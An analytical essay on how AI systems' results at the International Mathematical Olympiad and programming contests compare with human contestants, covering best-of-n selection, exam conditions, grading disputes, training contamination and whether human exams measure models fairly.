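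Results on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and gives players a rating, show how much each step added.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, after extra training on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full contest strategy | 2214 | 98th |
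| o3, without a hand-built strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

The specialised system gained 541 rating points over o1. Extra training added 134 of them, and the other 407 came from better choices among the programs that the trained model had already written. People who say that a company prepared a model for a contest may mean either extra training or better selection, but only the training resembles a student's practice.

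The strategy also helped at the IOI itself, where o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, close to the middle of the human field. With 50 randomly chosen submissions per problem, it would have scored about 156 on average. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems with the same submission limit, and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360.

The paper concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace strategies designed by people. This seems right but incomplete. When answers were hard to check, o3 often wrote a simple, slow program alongside its fast one and compared their outputs. No one had designed that strategy for it, and it does part of what o1-ioi's elaborate selection procedure did.

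However, OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, and the version it tested on the IOI also had newer training data, so the comparison doesn't show that a model without preparation can beat one with it. It is more like comparing a student who has a coach's checklist with an older student who has trained for much longer and no longer needs one.

Other companies have disclosed less about their programming results. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, note that claims of gold-level performance by proprietary models often come "with undisclosed methods". They reached gold level on the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, and published the procedure they used during the exam. Others can therefore repeat the exam, but they can't tell from the downloaded model what it was trained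 on.

### What the 2026 entrants disclosed

Huawei and Xiaohongshu said more about the exam than about training when they announced their perfect scores in July 2026, and they did not describe the training data for either model. Huawei said that Celia had shown comprehensive problem-solving abilities in several areas of mathematics, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions by a deadline.

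In August, Xiaohongshu released more information and a downloadable model, dots3-note preview, from the same series as its IMO entrant. The model has 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and uses 16 billion at a time, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026). The outlet adds that a technical blog covers the company's new training methods for complex reasoning and long tasks. 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026) credits the perfect score to a self-correction mechanism.

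The release lets outsiders test a model closely related to the IMO entrant on problems they choose, which they couldn't do with either of the 2025 models when those results came out. But the model's parameters don't reveal how many olympiad problems it was trained on or who graded its attempts.

### Seeing the test and practising for it

A model's high score may raise one of two different concerns about its training. One is contamination, where the training data includes the actual test problems or their answers. The other is training on the test task, where the model trains on problems of the same genre but not on the test problems themselves.

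Researchers have differed on whether training on similar problems counts as contamination. HELM, a broad 2022 comparison of language models, counted exposure to the test's distribution as a form of contamination, so a model could count as contaminated because it had trained on other problems of the same type. By that standard, every IMO contestant is contaminated too, since they all practise on olympiad problems. Later authors call such training legitimate but confounding, because if one model has had much more of it than another, the difference in their scores doesn't show which has more general ability. Some researchers try to correct for this by giving models equal practice before testing them.

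The distinction matters because the usual safeguards deal only with contamination. Keeping IMO problems secret makes it very unlikely that a model has memorised the answers, but it doesn't stop a company from training on every olympiad problem ever published. 字母榜 relies on this secrecy when it argues that no one can train specifically for the problems and that a perfect score must therefore reflect real strength.

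The published studies included safeguards against contamination. Hubert and colleagues removed documents from AlphaProof's practice material that were too similar to the test problems, and they excluded all Lean code from pretraining. They acknowledge that the pretraining text may still have included ordinary-language discussions of some past IMO problems. The protection was much stronger for the 2024 IMO, because they stopped the main training and fixed the system's settings before the problems came out.

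OpenAI tested o1 on Codeforces contests held after its training data ended, and searched that data for problems that resembled the test problems. Such searches are good at finding copies, but probably worse at finding old problems that look different from a test problem and share its key idea. That kind of overlap can also help a student who has studied many old problems.

Choosing a training method by its results on a past exam falls somewhere between contamination and ordinary practice. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* used the 2025 IOI to decide which changes to its system's training and exam procedure to keep. Even if none of the 2025 problems entered the training data, the system was partly fitted to that exam. Its 2026 IOI result is therefore better evidence than its 2025 result of how it will do on a new contest.

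### A contestant and a model compared

Human contestants study past papers too, and a diligent one can get through most of them. The 258 problems in formal-imo would take three to six months at an hour each and Chen's pace of 10 to 20 hours a week. Access to the IMO's archive therefore can't be the main difference between a contestant and a model. They differ more in how much other practice they get and how quickly it is marked.

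In the table, the contestant's hours come from Chen's rough estimate for himself, and the number of problems assumes about an hour for each.

| | Human contestant | AlphaProof (2024) | Large language models (2025 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems seen | Perhaps a few thousand, including past papers | About 1 million, in about 80 million formal versions, plus hundreds of thousands of variants of each hard exam problem | Not disclosed for the Google, OpenAI, Huawei or Xiaohongshu entrants when they announced their results |
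| Feedback | Official solutions, self-checking, and comments from coaches on some attempts | Automatic checking of every proof | Reinforcement learning at Google and OpenAI, with few details of the grading |
| Duration | Roughly 2,500 to 5,000 hours over about five years | About 80,000 TPU days of main practice, then two to three days for each exam problem it solved | Total not disclosed; OpenAI's final push lasted about two months |
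| Breadth of other learning | School subjects, languages and everyday life | Code and mathematical text | Text on a very wide range of subjects |
| What is publicly known | Coaches' methods and past papers, but rarely one student's full training history | Most of the method, the amounts of data and the computing power | General descriptions of the methods, and a downloadable relative of Xiaohongshu's entrant |

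## Do the same exam rules make the comparison fair?

AI companies now try to follow the students' exam rules. In 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI wrote that the company had tested its model "under the same rules as human contestants", according to SpaceDaily (2025). The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools and no internet. This is much closer to the students' exam than AlphaProof's three days in 2024. But the IMO wrote its rules for teenagers writing by hand, and they leave many things unspecified when the entrant is a computer program.

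### Seven ways to change an olympiad

Just after the 2025 contest, the mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, wrote on Mastodon that AI capability can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what resources and help a tool gets and how people report the results. He wrote that people tend instead to treat capability as a single quantity, so that a task is either within reach of current tools or not.

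Tao asked his readers to imagine an IMO team of six students and their leader, who is often a professional mathematician. Tao then changed the format of the exam in seven ways, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces in full:

- The students get several days for each problem. Or they keep the usual four and a half hours but spend them in a time acceleration machine, where months or years pass for them.
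- The leader rewrites the problems beforehand in a format the students find easier.
- The students may use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks and the internet.
- All six work on the same problem at once and tell each other about partial progress and dead ends.
- The leader suggests good approaches, and steps in when a student spends too long on a bad one.
- Each student gives the leader a solution, and the leader submits only the best one for each problem.
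- If no student finds a satisfactory solution, the leader quietly withdraws the team, and nobody ever learns that it took part.

The students still write every solution, but a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of these altered ones. Tao concluded that people should be wary of simple comparisons between models, or between models and students, without a controlled test that the competitors hadn't chosen themselves. He would not comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest. He added that he wasn't referring to any single result.

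Most of Tao's changes have real counterparts. AlphaProof's developers had extra days in 2024, and Marcus (2025) reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that people also had to preprocess the problems manually before the system could attempt them. Google's hints to Gemini in 2025 were a mild version of the leader's advice, since Google wrote them in advance and kept them general.

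The equivalent of the time machine is now fairly ordinary. The chip company NVIDIA officially entered the 2026 IMO with a system built from three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, and kept to the students' exam sessions. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition run took about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 200 days of work for a single chip. The system generated 2.31 billion tokens, which would take a person about 13 years to read. The nine-hour limit doesn't constrain a company much if it can add more chips.

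### The arithmetic of best-of-n

Submitting only the best script is the easiest of Tao's changes to quantify. AI developers call this best-of-*n*, where the model generates *n* solutions and only the one judged best goes to the graders. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compares it to several students working separately and then meeting to choose one solution to submit.

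Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the attempts are independent, and whoever chooses among them always recognises a correct proof. The entry then fails only if all *n* attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a single attempt has a 20% chance, more attempts give:

| Attempts | Chance that all fail | Chance of submitting a correct proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
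| 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 8 | 17% | 83% |
| 32 | 0.08% | 99.9% |

If six students work independently and each has a one-in-five chance of solving a problem, pooling their scripts would give them a solution about three times in four, though none of them would be better at mathematics.

Real attempts are not independent, because they come from the same model and tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems on 40% of its attempts and never solves the other half. A single attempt at a randomly chosen problem still has a 20% chance of success, but 32 attempts raise that only to about 50%, which is the limit for any number of attempts. If the model instead always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, the chance stays at 20% however many attempts it makes.

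NVIDIA's system began each problem with 384 attempts, 128 from each of three versions of its model. The developers used eight different prompts to make the attempts less alike. For example, one prompt told the model to look for useful lemmas first, and another told it to search for counterexamples. The developers split the attempts between versions because, in their experiments, doubling the attempts from one version added little, while a second version solved problems that the first could not. A group of students pooling their work is a better analogy for this mix of versions than for repeated runs of one model.

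Choosing the best proof is hard too. If the system picks at random, its chance of success stays at 20% however many attempts it makes. If it picks a correct proof 60% of the time when there is one, 32 independent attempts give it about a 60% chance of success, even though the chance that at least one proof is correct is 99.9%. More attempts also make it more likely that at least one wrong proof will look convincing.

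NVIDIA's system accepted a proof only if all 16 of its automated judgments rated it complete and correct, and it scored each finalist another 48 times before choosing what to submit. On problems 3 and 6, it still gave substantial credit to proofs that earned only one point each from the official graders. A separate panel of models later made the same mistake, so Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot. More judgments from similar models would probably not have helped.

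### MathArena's 32 attempts

*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on contest problems soon after they come out, used best-of-32 to test six publicly available models on the 2025 IMO. Each model wrote 32 proofs for a problem, then compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament until one remained, and human graders marked that proof. Each model did this four times per problem, writing 768 proofs in total to produce 24 answers.

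GPT-5 did best, averaging 16 points out of 42, three short of bronze. Its 24 answers cost about $200. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro earned its 13 points on this exam through the same procedure, so selection raised even that modest score a lot.

One judge looked briefly at some of the proofs before selection and found many of them very weak. The judge estimated that scores would probably have fallen below 10%, or about four points, without the tournament. If this quick impression is roughly right, selection multiplied GPT-5's score by about four. The judge also noticed that some rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the winners, though they contained more factual errors.

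With 128 attempts at each problem, GPT-5 averaged 6.8 points out of 7 on problem 5 and zero on problem 2. Either it never wrote a good proof for problem 2, or it wrote one but failed to select it. Either way, the result is far from what the simple formula predicts for a model with even a small independent chance of success on each attempt.

Selection is only one part of a harness, the software that decides how to prompt a model and what to do with its output. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives results for five models on the 2026 IMO problems, both in their providers' own coding agents and in a harness called AutoFyn. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its provider's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which took it past the gold cut-off of 29. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points. The models below the top failed to solve problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs, whichever harness they used. The developers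 of AutoFyn ran this test, and other AI models did most of the grading, with three past medallists reviewing it. Even so, GLM 5.2's gain of 11 points is large for a change in exam conditions alone.

### One contestant or a team?

Parallel attempts aren't obviously unfair. Students also try several approaches to a problem and write up only the one that works. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares a model's parallel runs to a person's neurons firing at the same time, and points out that AI systems can work this way outside contests too.

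Shortly before the 2025 contest, Myers (2025) proposed a sensible rule. An AI may make many attempts, but it must choose which ones to submit itself, and it should submit about as much as a person might write. Humans should not pick the best of a hundred proofs, because recognising a correct proof is part of the skill the exam tests. NVIDIA's system met this standard, since it chose its own submissions.

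Myers's rule lets us decide whether the result belongs to the AI system, but not whether the system is as able as a student with the same score. The student worked alone for nine hours, while the system may have made many attempts. There may be no right number of attempts for that comparison, so companies should at least report how many they used.

### Conditions in 2025 and 2026

Students take the exam under the same conditions every year, but the AI companies' conditions have varied, and the public knows some of them only from the companies.

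| | Students | Google, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026 | NVIDIA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Same limit | Same limit | A fixed deadline | Same limit |
| Tools | Pens, rulers and compasses | No tools or internet, but a collection of solutions | No tools or internet | Not reported | No tools or internet |
| Human involvement | None, except to clarify wording | General hints written beforehand | None reported | Forbidden during the test, according to Xiaohongshu | None reported; the system chose its submissions |
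| Graders | Team leaders and IMO coordinators | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI | IMO organisers | Official IMO graders |
| Release of problems | At the start of each session | No formal rule | No formal rule | After the students' exam | After the students' exam |
| Reporting of failures | The IMO publishes every score | No formal rule; disclosed its miss on problem 6 | No formal rule; disclosed its miss on problem 6 | Companies announced their own scores | Disclosed its failures on problems 3 and 6 |

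The "no formal rule" entries come from *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, which says no agreement or regulation governed AI participation in 2025. The 2026 arrangements were better. Holding the problems back until the students had finished protected their exam, but solutions may have started to appear online by then. The deadline and the ban on internet access therefore matter more for a model than for a student in a supervised hall.

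Official grading doesn't verify these conditions. Scientific American reports that in 2025 the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether people had been involved.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence added a track for AI models in 2026 and set out its conditions in advance (IOAI, 2026). Organisations had to register by 15 July for a contest in early August. They received the tasks when the students' rounds began and had six hours on each of two days to submit answers.

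Registration helps with the last of Tao's changes, silent withdrawal. The best-of-n formula applies to companies as well as to attempts. If eight companies enter independently and each has a 20% chance of a gold-level score, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will get one. If the others don't report their results, the public will overestimate how reliable the systems are. A public list of entrants would show which results are missing, just as the IMO's results include students' zeros.

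### OpenAI's choice of graders

OpenAI's 2025 score caused an argument because the company had arranged its own grading. Google DeepMind's Thang Luong was among the critics, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) stressed that IMO coordinators had graded its model by the criteria they used for students.

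OpenAI's 35 points were exactly the cut-off for gold, so different graders could have changed the medal to silver by taking off one point. Coordinators also have a confidential marking scheme that outside graders lack. These schemes take a lot of work to write. Chen missed an opening ceremony to help write one for a single problem, and the first draft took nearly all day.

OpenAI had some excuse for staying outside the official process. According to Willison, Noam Brown said that the IMO had invited the company to take part in a version that used Lean, which it declined, but had never approached it about proofs in ordinary language. But Myers's protocol, published about two and a half weeks before the exam, called for grading by the coordinators who had marked students' work on the same problems.

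Some official-sounding claims in 2025 were also weaker than they looked. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes representatives of unnamed companies carrying laptops at the closing party and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot, without the usual discussion with other markers. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), who was there, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and says that someone outside the AI companies should set the test conditions. Google's result had firmer support because Dolinar publicly confirmed the score.

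The argument affects the claim to "gold" more than the mathematics, because OpenAI and Google both published their proofs and anyone competent can check them. One reader who went through both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 thought they would all have earned full marks, although OpenAI's proof for problem 4 was repetitive. Three medallists are unlikely to have all accepted five badly flawed proofs, but they could easily have missed a flaw worth one point. A company that relies on AI graders instead may overestimate its score. NVIDIA's own system put its 2026 total at about 32, but the official graders gave it 30.

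### Does it matter how long the system took?

Many AI researchers care more about whether a machine can solve these problems at all than about fairness to students. To them, a time limit is a minor detail, because if a system can find a proof in three days this year, engineers will probably soon make it faster and cheaper.

Jason Rute (2021) made a version of this argument years before any system came close to a gold medal. He wrote that if a team used enormous computing power, people could debate whether it had really earned the medal, but the work could still be good research. In his reply to Tao, Mowshowitz similarly accepted the objections but thought they mattered mainly for comparing models of roughly similar ability. He argued that almost any high school student would still score zero, even with all of Tao's changes except proof assistants, internet searches and very obvious hints.

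Costs have fallen quickly. In MathArena's 2025 test, one run of GPT-5 through the six problems cost about $54 and fell short of bronze. A year later, a run that reached gold level cost about 12 cents, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026). Cline sells an AI coding tool and ran the test itself, and the two exams differed in difficulty, so the exact ratio means little, but it is hard to doubt that costs fell.

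The reply works well for the claim that AI can solve problems of this kind. One correct proof shows that AI can solve that problem, however many attempts failed first. The reply also works for forecasts, because a slow, expensive success one year is a good reason to expect a cheap one soon.

But the argument covers only resources that engineering makes cheaper. It doesn't cover a hint from a mathematician, because faster chips won't provide one and a system that needs one hasn't solved the problem alone. Extra time doesn't always help, either. NVIDIA left its system running past the deadline. After almost eight and a half hours, it found a better solution to problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave 4 points out of 7, but its solution to problem 3 never improved.

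The reply also fails for claims about reliability. Someone who wants to use a model's proof needs to know how often its answers are right, and one success in 32 attempts is of little use if they can't tell which attempt succeeded. The reply also doesn't support the claim that a system is as able as a medallist. If the exam conditions don't matter, the system's score measures what it can eventually do with enough resources, which is different from what one student did in nine hours.

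### The rules cover only the exam

If the IMO made the rules as equal as it could, by giving each model one attempt, a fixed budget of computing power, no tools and the same graders as the students, the comparison would be a much fairer test of what each entrant can do under exam conditions. But it still would not show how each entrant had become able to do it.

NVIDIA's entry shows how much preparation those rules would not cover. Before the contest, its developers fine-tuned one version of the model on 414,890 examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs, drawn from 15,818 problems. They trained another version on 9,597 problems through reinforcement learning. None of this broke the exam rules, which also let students practise as much as they like.

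The IMO's age limit indirectly restricts how long students can prepare. A model has no such limit, and a company can train it on as many problems and with as much computing power as it can afford.

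## Do people and models find the same problems hard?

Two members of the Swiss team scored 29 points at the 2026 IMO, the minimum for gold. According to the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), both solved problems 1, 4 and 5 and got one point on problem 6. One also solved problem 3, about a game with a stick, but got nothing on problem 2, a geometry problem, while the other did the reverse.

Their equal totals came from different strengths, and an exam with two hard geometry problems might well have given them different scores. Among students, such differences are mostly individual. But if models as a group find different problems hard than students do, the choice of problems in a given year can raise or lower all the models' scores relative to the students'.

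### Equal totals, different strengths

Suppose a contest paper has two routine problems, two that need spatial insight and two that can be solved by long calculation, and that a student and a model each solve four of the six.

| | Student | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Two routine problems | 14 | 14 |
| Two problems that need spatial insight | 14 | 0 |
| Two problems that yield to long calculation | 0 | 14 |
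| Total | 28 | 28 |

If next year's paper has one spatial problem and three long calculations, the model will score 35 and the student 21, though neither has changed.

In testing, a question, or item, shows differential item functioning (DIF) when examinees of equal underlying ability but from different groups have systematically different chances of answering it correctly (*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, 2025).

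A test that works the same way in every group has measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the scores on the items, ξ for the underlying ability, g for the group, and F for the distribution of scores. Once we know an entrant's ability, knowing whether it is a student or a model should not help us predict its scores any better.

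They also give a simple model of the score on item i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

The score on a problem is a starting value α, plus ability multiplied by a weight λ, plus noise ε. If α is higher for models, they tend to score higher on the problem than equally able students. If λ is lower for models, the problem separates strong models from weak ones less well than it separates strong students from weak ones. That might happen if most models' training data included a solution to a very similar problem.

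Differential item functioning (DIF) doesn't necessarily make a problem bad. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, studied 42,180 items written for American state tests and found that many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the tests covered on purpose. The IMO also includes geometry deliberately, so the organisers would have no reason to drop it if models turned out to be bad at it. But the comparison between students and models would then depend on how much geometry the exam contained.

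A formal check for differential item functioning (DIF) needs many items and many examinees, but the IMO has only six problems a year. The evidence from the contest is therefore informal and comes mostly from comparing which problems people and models solved, and how.

### What a difficulty rating includes

Evan Chen rates olympiad problems from 0 to 60 in steps of 5 in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025). A problem rated 5 is the easiest that belongs at the IMO, and 25 is medium. He expects no country to get full marks on a problem rated 40. Only a handful of students solve a problem rated 50, which he calls "brutal".

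The ratings measure how hard problems are for well-trained people in a timed exam, so they include some kinds of difficulty that may hardly affect a model. For example, a long but routine calculation raises a problem's rating, and Chen gives a rating of 55 to problems that are too tedious for a four-and-a-half-hour exam.

Students' scores are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. On problem 3 in 2017, contestants averaged 0.042 points out of 7. Chen rates it only 40, the same as problem 2 that year, because he thinks students used up their time on problem 2. When he gave problem 3 to students on its own, many solved it. If a developer runs its model on each problem separately, the model doesn't have to divide its time among them, so students' scores may make a problem 3 or 6 that they barely attempted look harder than it is.

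Chen tells readers not to take the ratings seriously, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes them as the closest we can get to an authoritative expert opinion.

### The gap in the 2025 paper

Epoch AI used the difficulty ratings to argue that the two AI gold medals of 2025 showed little progress. The first five problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth was rated 50. The Google and OpenAI models missed only the sixth, and no problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the limit of their ability could have been almost anywhere in that range.

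This was bad luck, because the IMO usually has two hard problems. Chen had rated five of the six problems at 25 or below in only one other year since 2000. Earlier systems had already solved harder problems than those five. By May 2025, Gemini Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved a 2024 IMO problem rated 40.

Students' results support this reading of the paper. Only six of the 630 contestants fully solved problem 6, according to Willison. Problem 3 had by far the highest average score of any problem 3 or 6 since 2000, according to a blog post quoted in the forum thread *Maxproof* (ilreb, 2026). Chen, who helped mark problem 3, writes in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) that he wrote a full solution within about an hour, though he normally feels lucky to solve a problem of that kind in four and a half hours.

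Epoch AI did credit the models with greater reliability, since each had a single submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. That is a bigger achievement than "little progress" suggests, because a mathematician can do much more with a system that is nearly always right on medium problems than with one that is sometimes right.

### Different routes to the same marks

The easiest problem for people in 2025 was problem 1, which Chen rated at 5, but none of the publicly available models in MathArena's original test solved it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top scorer in that test, solved problem 3, which Chen rated at 25.

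Problem 1 is about covering a triangular array of points with n lines. People can solve it by noticing that, when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle, and repeating the step reduces it to n = 3, which is easy to check. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence. The Google and OpenAI models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI thinks they lacked the spatial intuition to see that the smaller triangle was the same shape, and guesses that they needed extra thinking time to work around this lack.

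An even clearer reversal occurred in 2024. About a third of the students solved problem 5, and almost none solved problem 6. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 5.

Problem 6 was about functions with a certain property. People solve it by proving general facts about such functions, starting with the fact that they never take the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly, which produced what Epoch AI calls a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. The organisers' guide for markers had seven solutions, and none looked like AlphaProof's.

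In Problem 5, a snail called Turbo has to cross a grid with one hidden monster in every row except the first and last. Solving it depends on seeing how the snail can get around a monster it has found. Chen marked this problem too, and could often tell from the drawings what a student was doing even when he couldn't read the language. Having to work in Lean might have been part of AlphaProof's difficulty, but o4-mini-high, which reads ordinary language, also failed in all 100 of Epoch AI's attempts.

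Language models similarly avoid pictures in geometry by putting the diagram on coordinate axes and working through pages of equations, which usually takes too long for a student in an exam. They still did this on the hardest geometry problem of the 2026 USAMO, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*, a secondhand summary of MathArena's results.

Markers rightly give seven points for any valid proof. But a student's seven points on problem 1 in 2025 are evidence of spatial insight, while a model's may only show that it can do a lot of algebra without a mistake. Epoch AI suspected in 2025 that long calculation of this kind would not solve most interesting mathematical problems. It may have underrated the ability, since doing calculations that would exhaust a person is useful in itself.

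### Recalling instead of inventing

The problems a solver has seen before can also change how hard a new one is. Chen quotes the olympiad trainer Arthur Engel, who wrote that a problem goes "from impossible to trivial" if a student has solved a related one in training. Chen himself found the solution to problem 1 from 2005 immediately, partly because he had seen a USAMO problem that helped. He then looked up the scores, saw that students from many top countries had missed the problem, and rated it 20, which is high for a problem 1.

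Chen assumes that the student has never seen very specialised results. For example, he rates problem 6 from 2007 at 50 on the assumption that the student doesn't know the combinatorial Nullstellensatz, a theorem that could make the problem trivial. This assumption is reasonable for teenagers but bad for a model trained on much of the mathematics on the web, which may only have to recognise that the theorem applies.

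Epoch AI says that using such knowledge wouldn't be cheating, but could indicate less innate mathematical skill if it replaced the creative step. The same is true of a student who happened to know the theorem. Students and models differ in how often this happens, and the only way to find out how often is to read the proofs. Readers can spot an obscure theorem when a proof cites it, but they may mistake an idea borrowed from a forgotten forum thread for an original one.

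### The 2026 problems

The 2026 paper had three problems on which the median student scored at most one point, so the perfect scores that year fill much of the gap that the 2025 paper left.

The scores of less successful models are more useful for judging which problems were hard. Cline ran eight models on the 2026 problems and published a score for each problem. The table compares the models' average scores with those of the second-placed team (from the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*, 2026) and the British team (from the British Mathematical Olympiad).

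| 2026 problem | Median student | Second-placed team, average | British team, average | Eight models, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (number theory) | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 (geometry) | 1 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 (a game with a stick) | 0 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 4 (a game with a paper triangle) | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 (algebra) | 2 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| 6 (number theory) | 0 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

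Every group did better on problems 1, 4 and 5 than on the other three. At this coarse level, people and models found the same problems hard.

Problem 5 looks like an exception, because seven of the eight models got full marks and the median student got only two points. But the two strong teams also found it easy. The problem asks for every function f on the positive numbers that satisfies the following for all x and y:

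√((x² + f(y)²)/2) ≥ (f(x) + y)/2 ≥ √(x·f(y))

Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, starts by replacing x with f(t) and y with t. The expressions on the left and right then both equal f(t), so the one in the middle must too. This means that t, f(t) and f(f(t)) are evenly spaced, and most of the remaining work is to show that the spacing is the same for every t. Students who have practised many such problems know to try substitutions that make the outer expressions equal. Preparation therefore probably explains the gap between the models and the median student on this problem, and much of the gap between the median student and the strong teams.

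Problem 3 has no such opening. Two players each mark up to n points on a stick, someone cuts it at every mark, and the players take turns choosing pieces. The solver has to find how much of the stick the first player can guarantee. In Chen's solution, the second player finds two groups of the first player's segments with nearly equal total lengths, then copies cuts from one group to the other so that the pieces pair off. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible groups, all with total lengths between 0 and 1, so two of these totals must differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). A more obvious strategy, in which the second player repeatedly cuts one of the two longest pieces, fails for some sticks when n = 5.

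Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI wrote that a language model that solved a problem 3 or 6 would have made at least a leap forward in writing proofs, and more than that if the proof was creative. The 2026 models met the first standard. Judging whether they met the second requires reading their proofs, because an elegant pairing argument and twenty pages of cases can both earn seven points.

Three models in Cline's results also scored 30 points, one more than the two Swiss students and a British student. Each of those students fully solved one of problems 2, 3 and 6 and got at most one point on each of the other two. The three models solved none of these problems but got two to four points on each. The students and models seem to differ in how they earned nearly equal totals, but the models' scores may be too high, because AI models did the grading and Cline kept each model's best score on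 each problem. AI graders had also been too generous to NVIDIA's unsuccessful proofs for problems 3 and 6. If official markers had given the three models one point for each unfinished problem, each model would have scored 24, one point above the cut-off for silver.

NVIDIA's officially graded entry also scored 30, and it followed the same pattern across problems as the students. Its scores differed from the British student's by one point on problem 3.

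### Can a human exam measure a model?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't interpret models' scores on human tests as measurements of human traits. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

They have two main reasons. Test developers choose and calibrate items using a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, that doesn't include models. The trait itself may also be organised differently in a model, or not exist there. They think that until someone has checked for measurement invariance, we can't treat equal scores from a person and a model as equal amounts of the same trait.

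The worked example is a personality test. People who are more open-minded tend to agree more strongly that they are inventive, and open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variance in 470 people's answers to that item. When GPT-4 took the test 100 times, the corresponding figure was about 6%.

This is weak evidence about mathematics exams. A personality item has no correct answer, and a hundred runs of one model aren't much like a hundred people, as Sühr and colleagues partly concede. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark they use as an example, is closer to the olympiad case. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer could raise a model's average considerably by training it on law, and it would be absurd to call that a gain in general intelligence. So uneven preparation can break invariance even between two models.

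*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) made a related objection to using human intelligence tests on AI systems. Developers can see the kinds of task in advance, work out a general solution and build it into a program. The paper instead recommends testing how well a system acquires new skills.

The literature review in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that the order of difficulty of questions on school and admissions tests is often similar for language models and people, but how similar varies widely between subjects and tests. Absolute difficulty matches much less closely. In one case, the typical error was 1.90 on a scale where the questions ranged only from −2 to 2.

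Different success rates alone wouldn't be a reason to reject the comparison, since a stronger group finds everything easier. Differences in the order of difficulty are more worrying, because greater ability can't easily explain why a model fails a problem that most students solve.

Models are also bad at predicting which problems people find hard. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that all the language models it tested had trouble identifying the hard items on a reading and writing test, and that GPT-5.4, an advanced model, tended to underestimate difficulty. A model asked to pick problems of medium difficulty for students may therefore pick the wrong ones.

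Sühr and colleagues discuss a reply based on the work of Moritz Hardt, who studies machine learning benchmarks. Hardt argues that a benchmark is useful if it ranks models reliably, whether or not it measures a trait. For example, image-recognition systems kept their ranking when researchers rebuilt two well-known test sets, although their accuracy changed. Sühr and colleagues accept this for models trained on the same data, but they point out that rankings can change when the training data differ, and a student and a model have learned from very different material.

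The objection does not weaken the claim that a model can solve olympiad problems. A personality questionnaire is useful only as a sign of something else, but a mathematician wants the proof itself.

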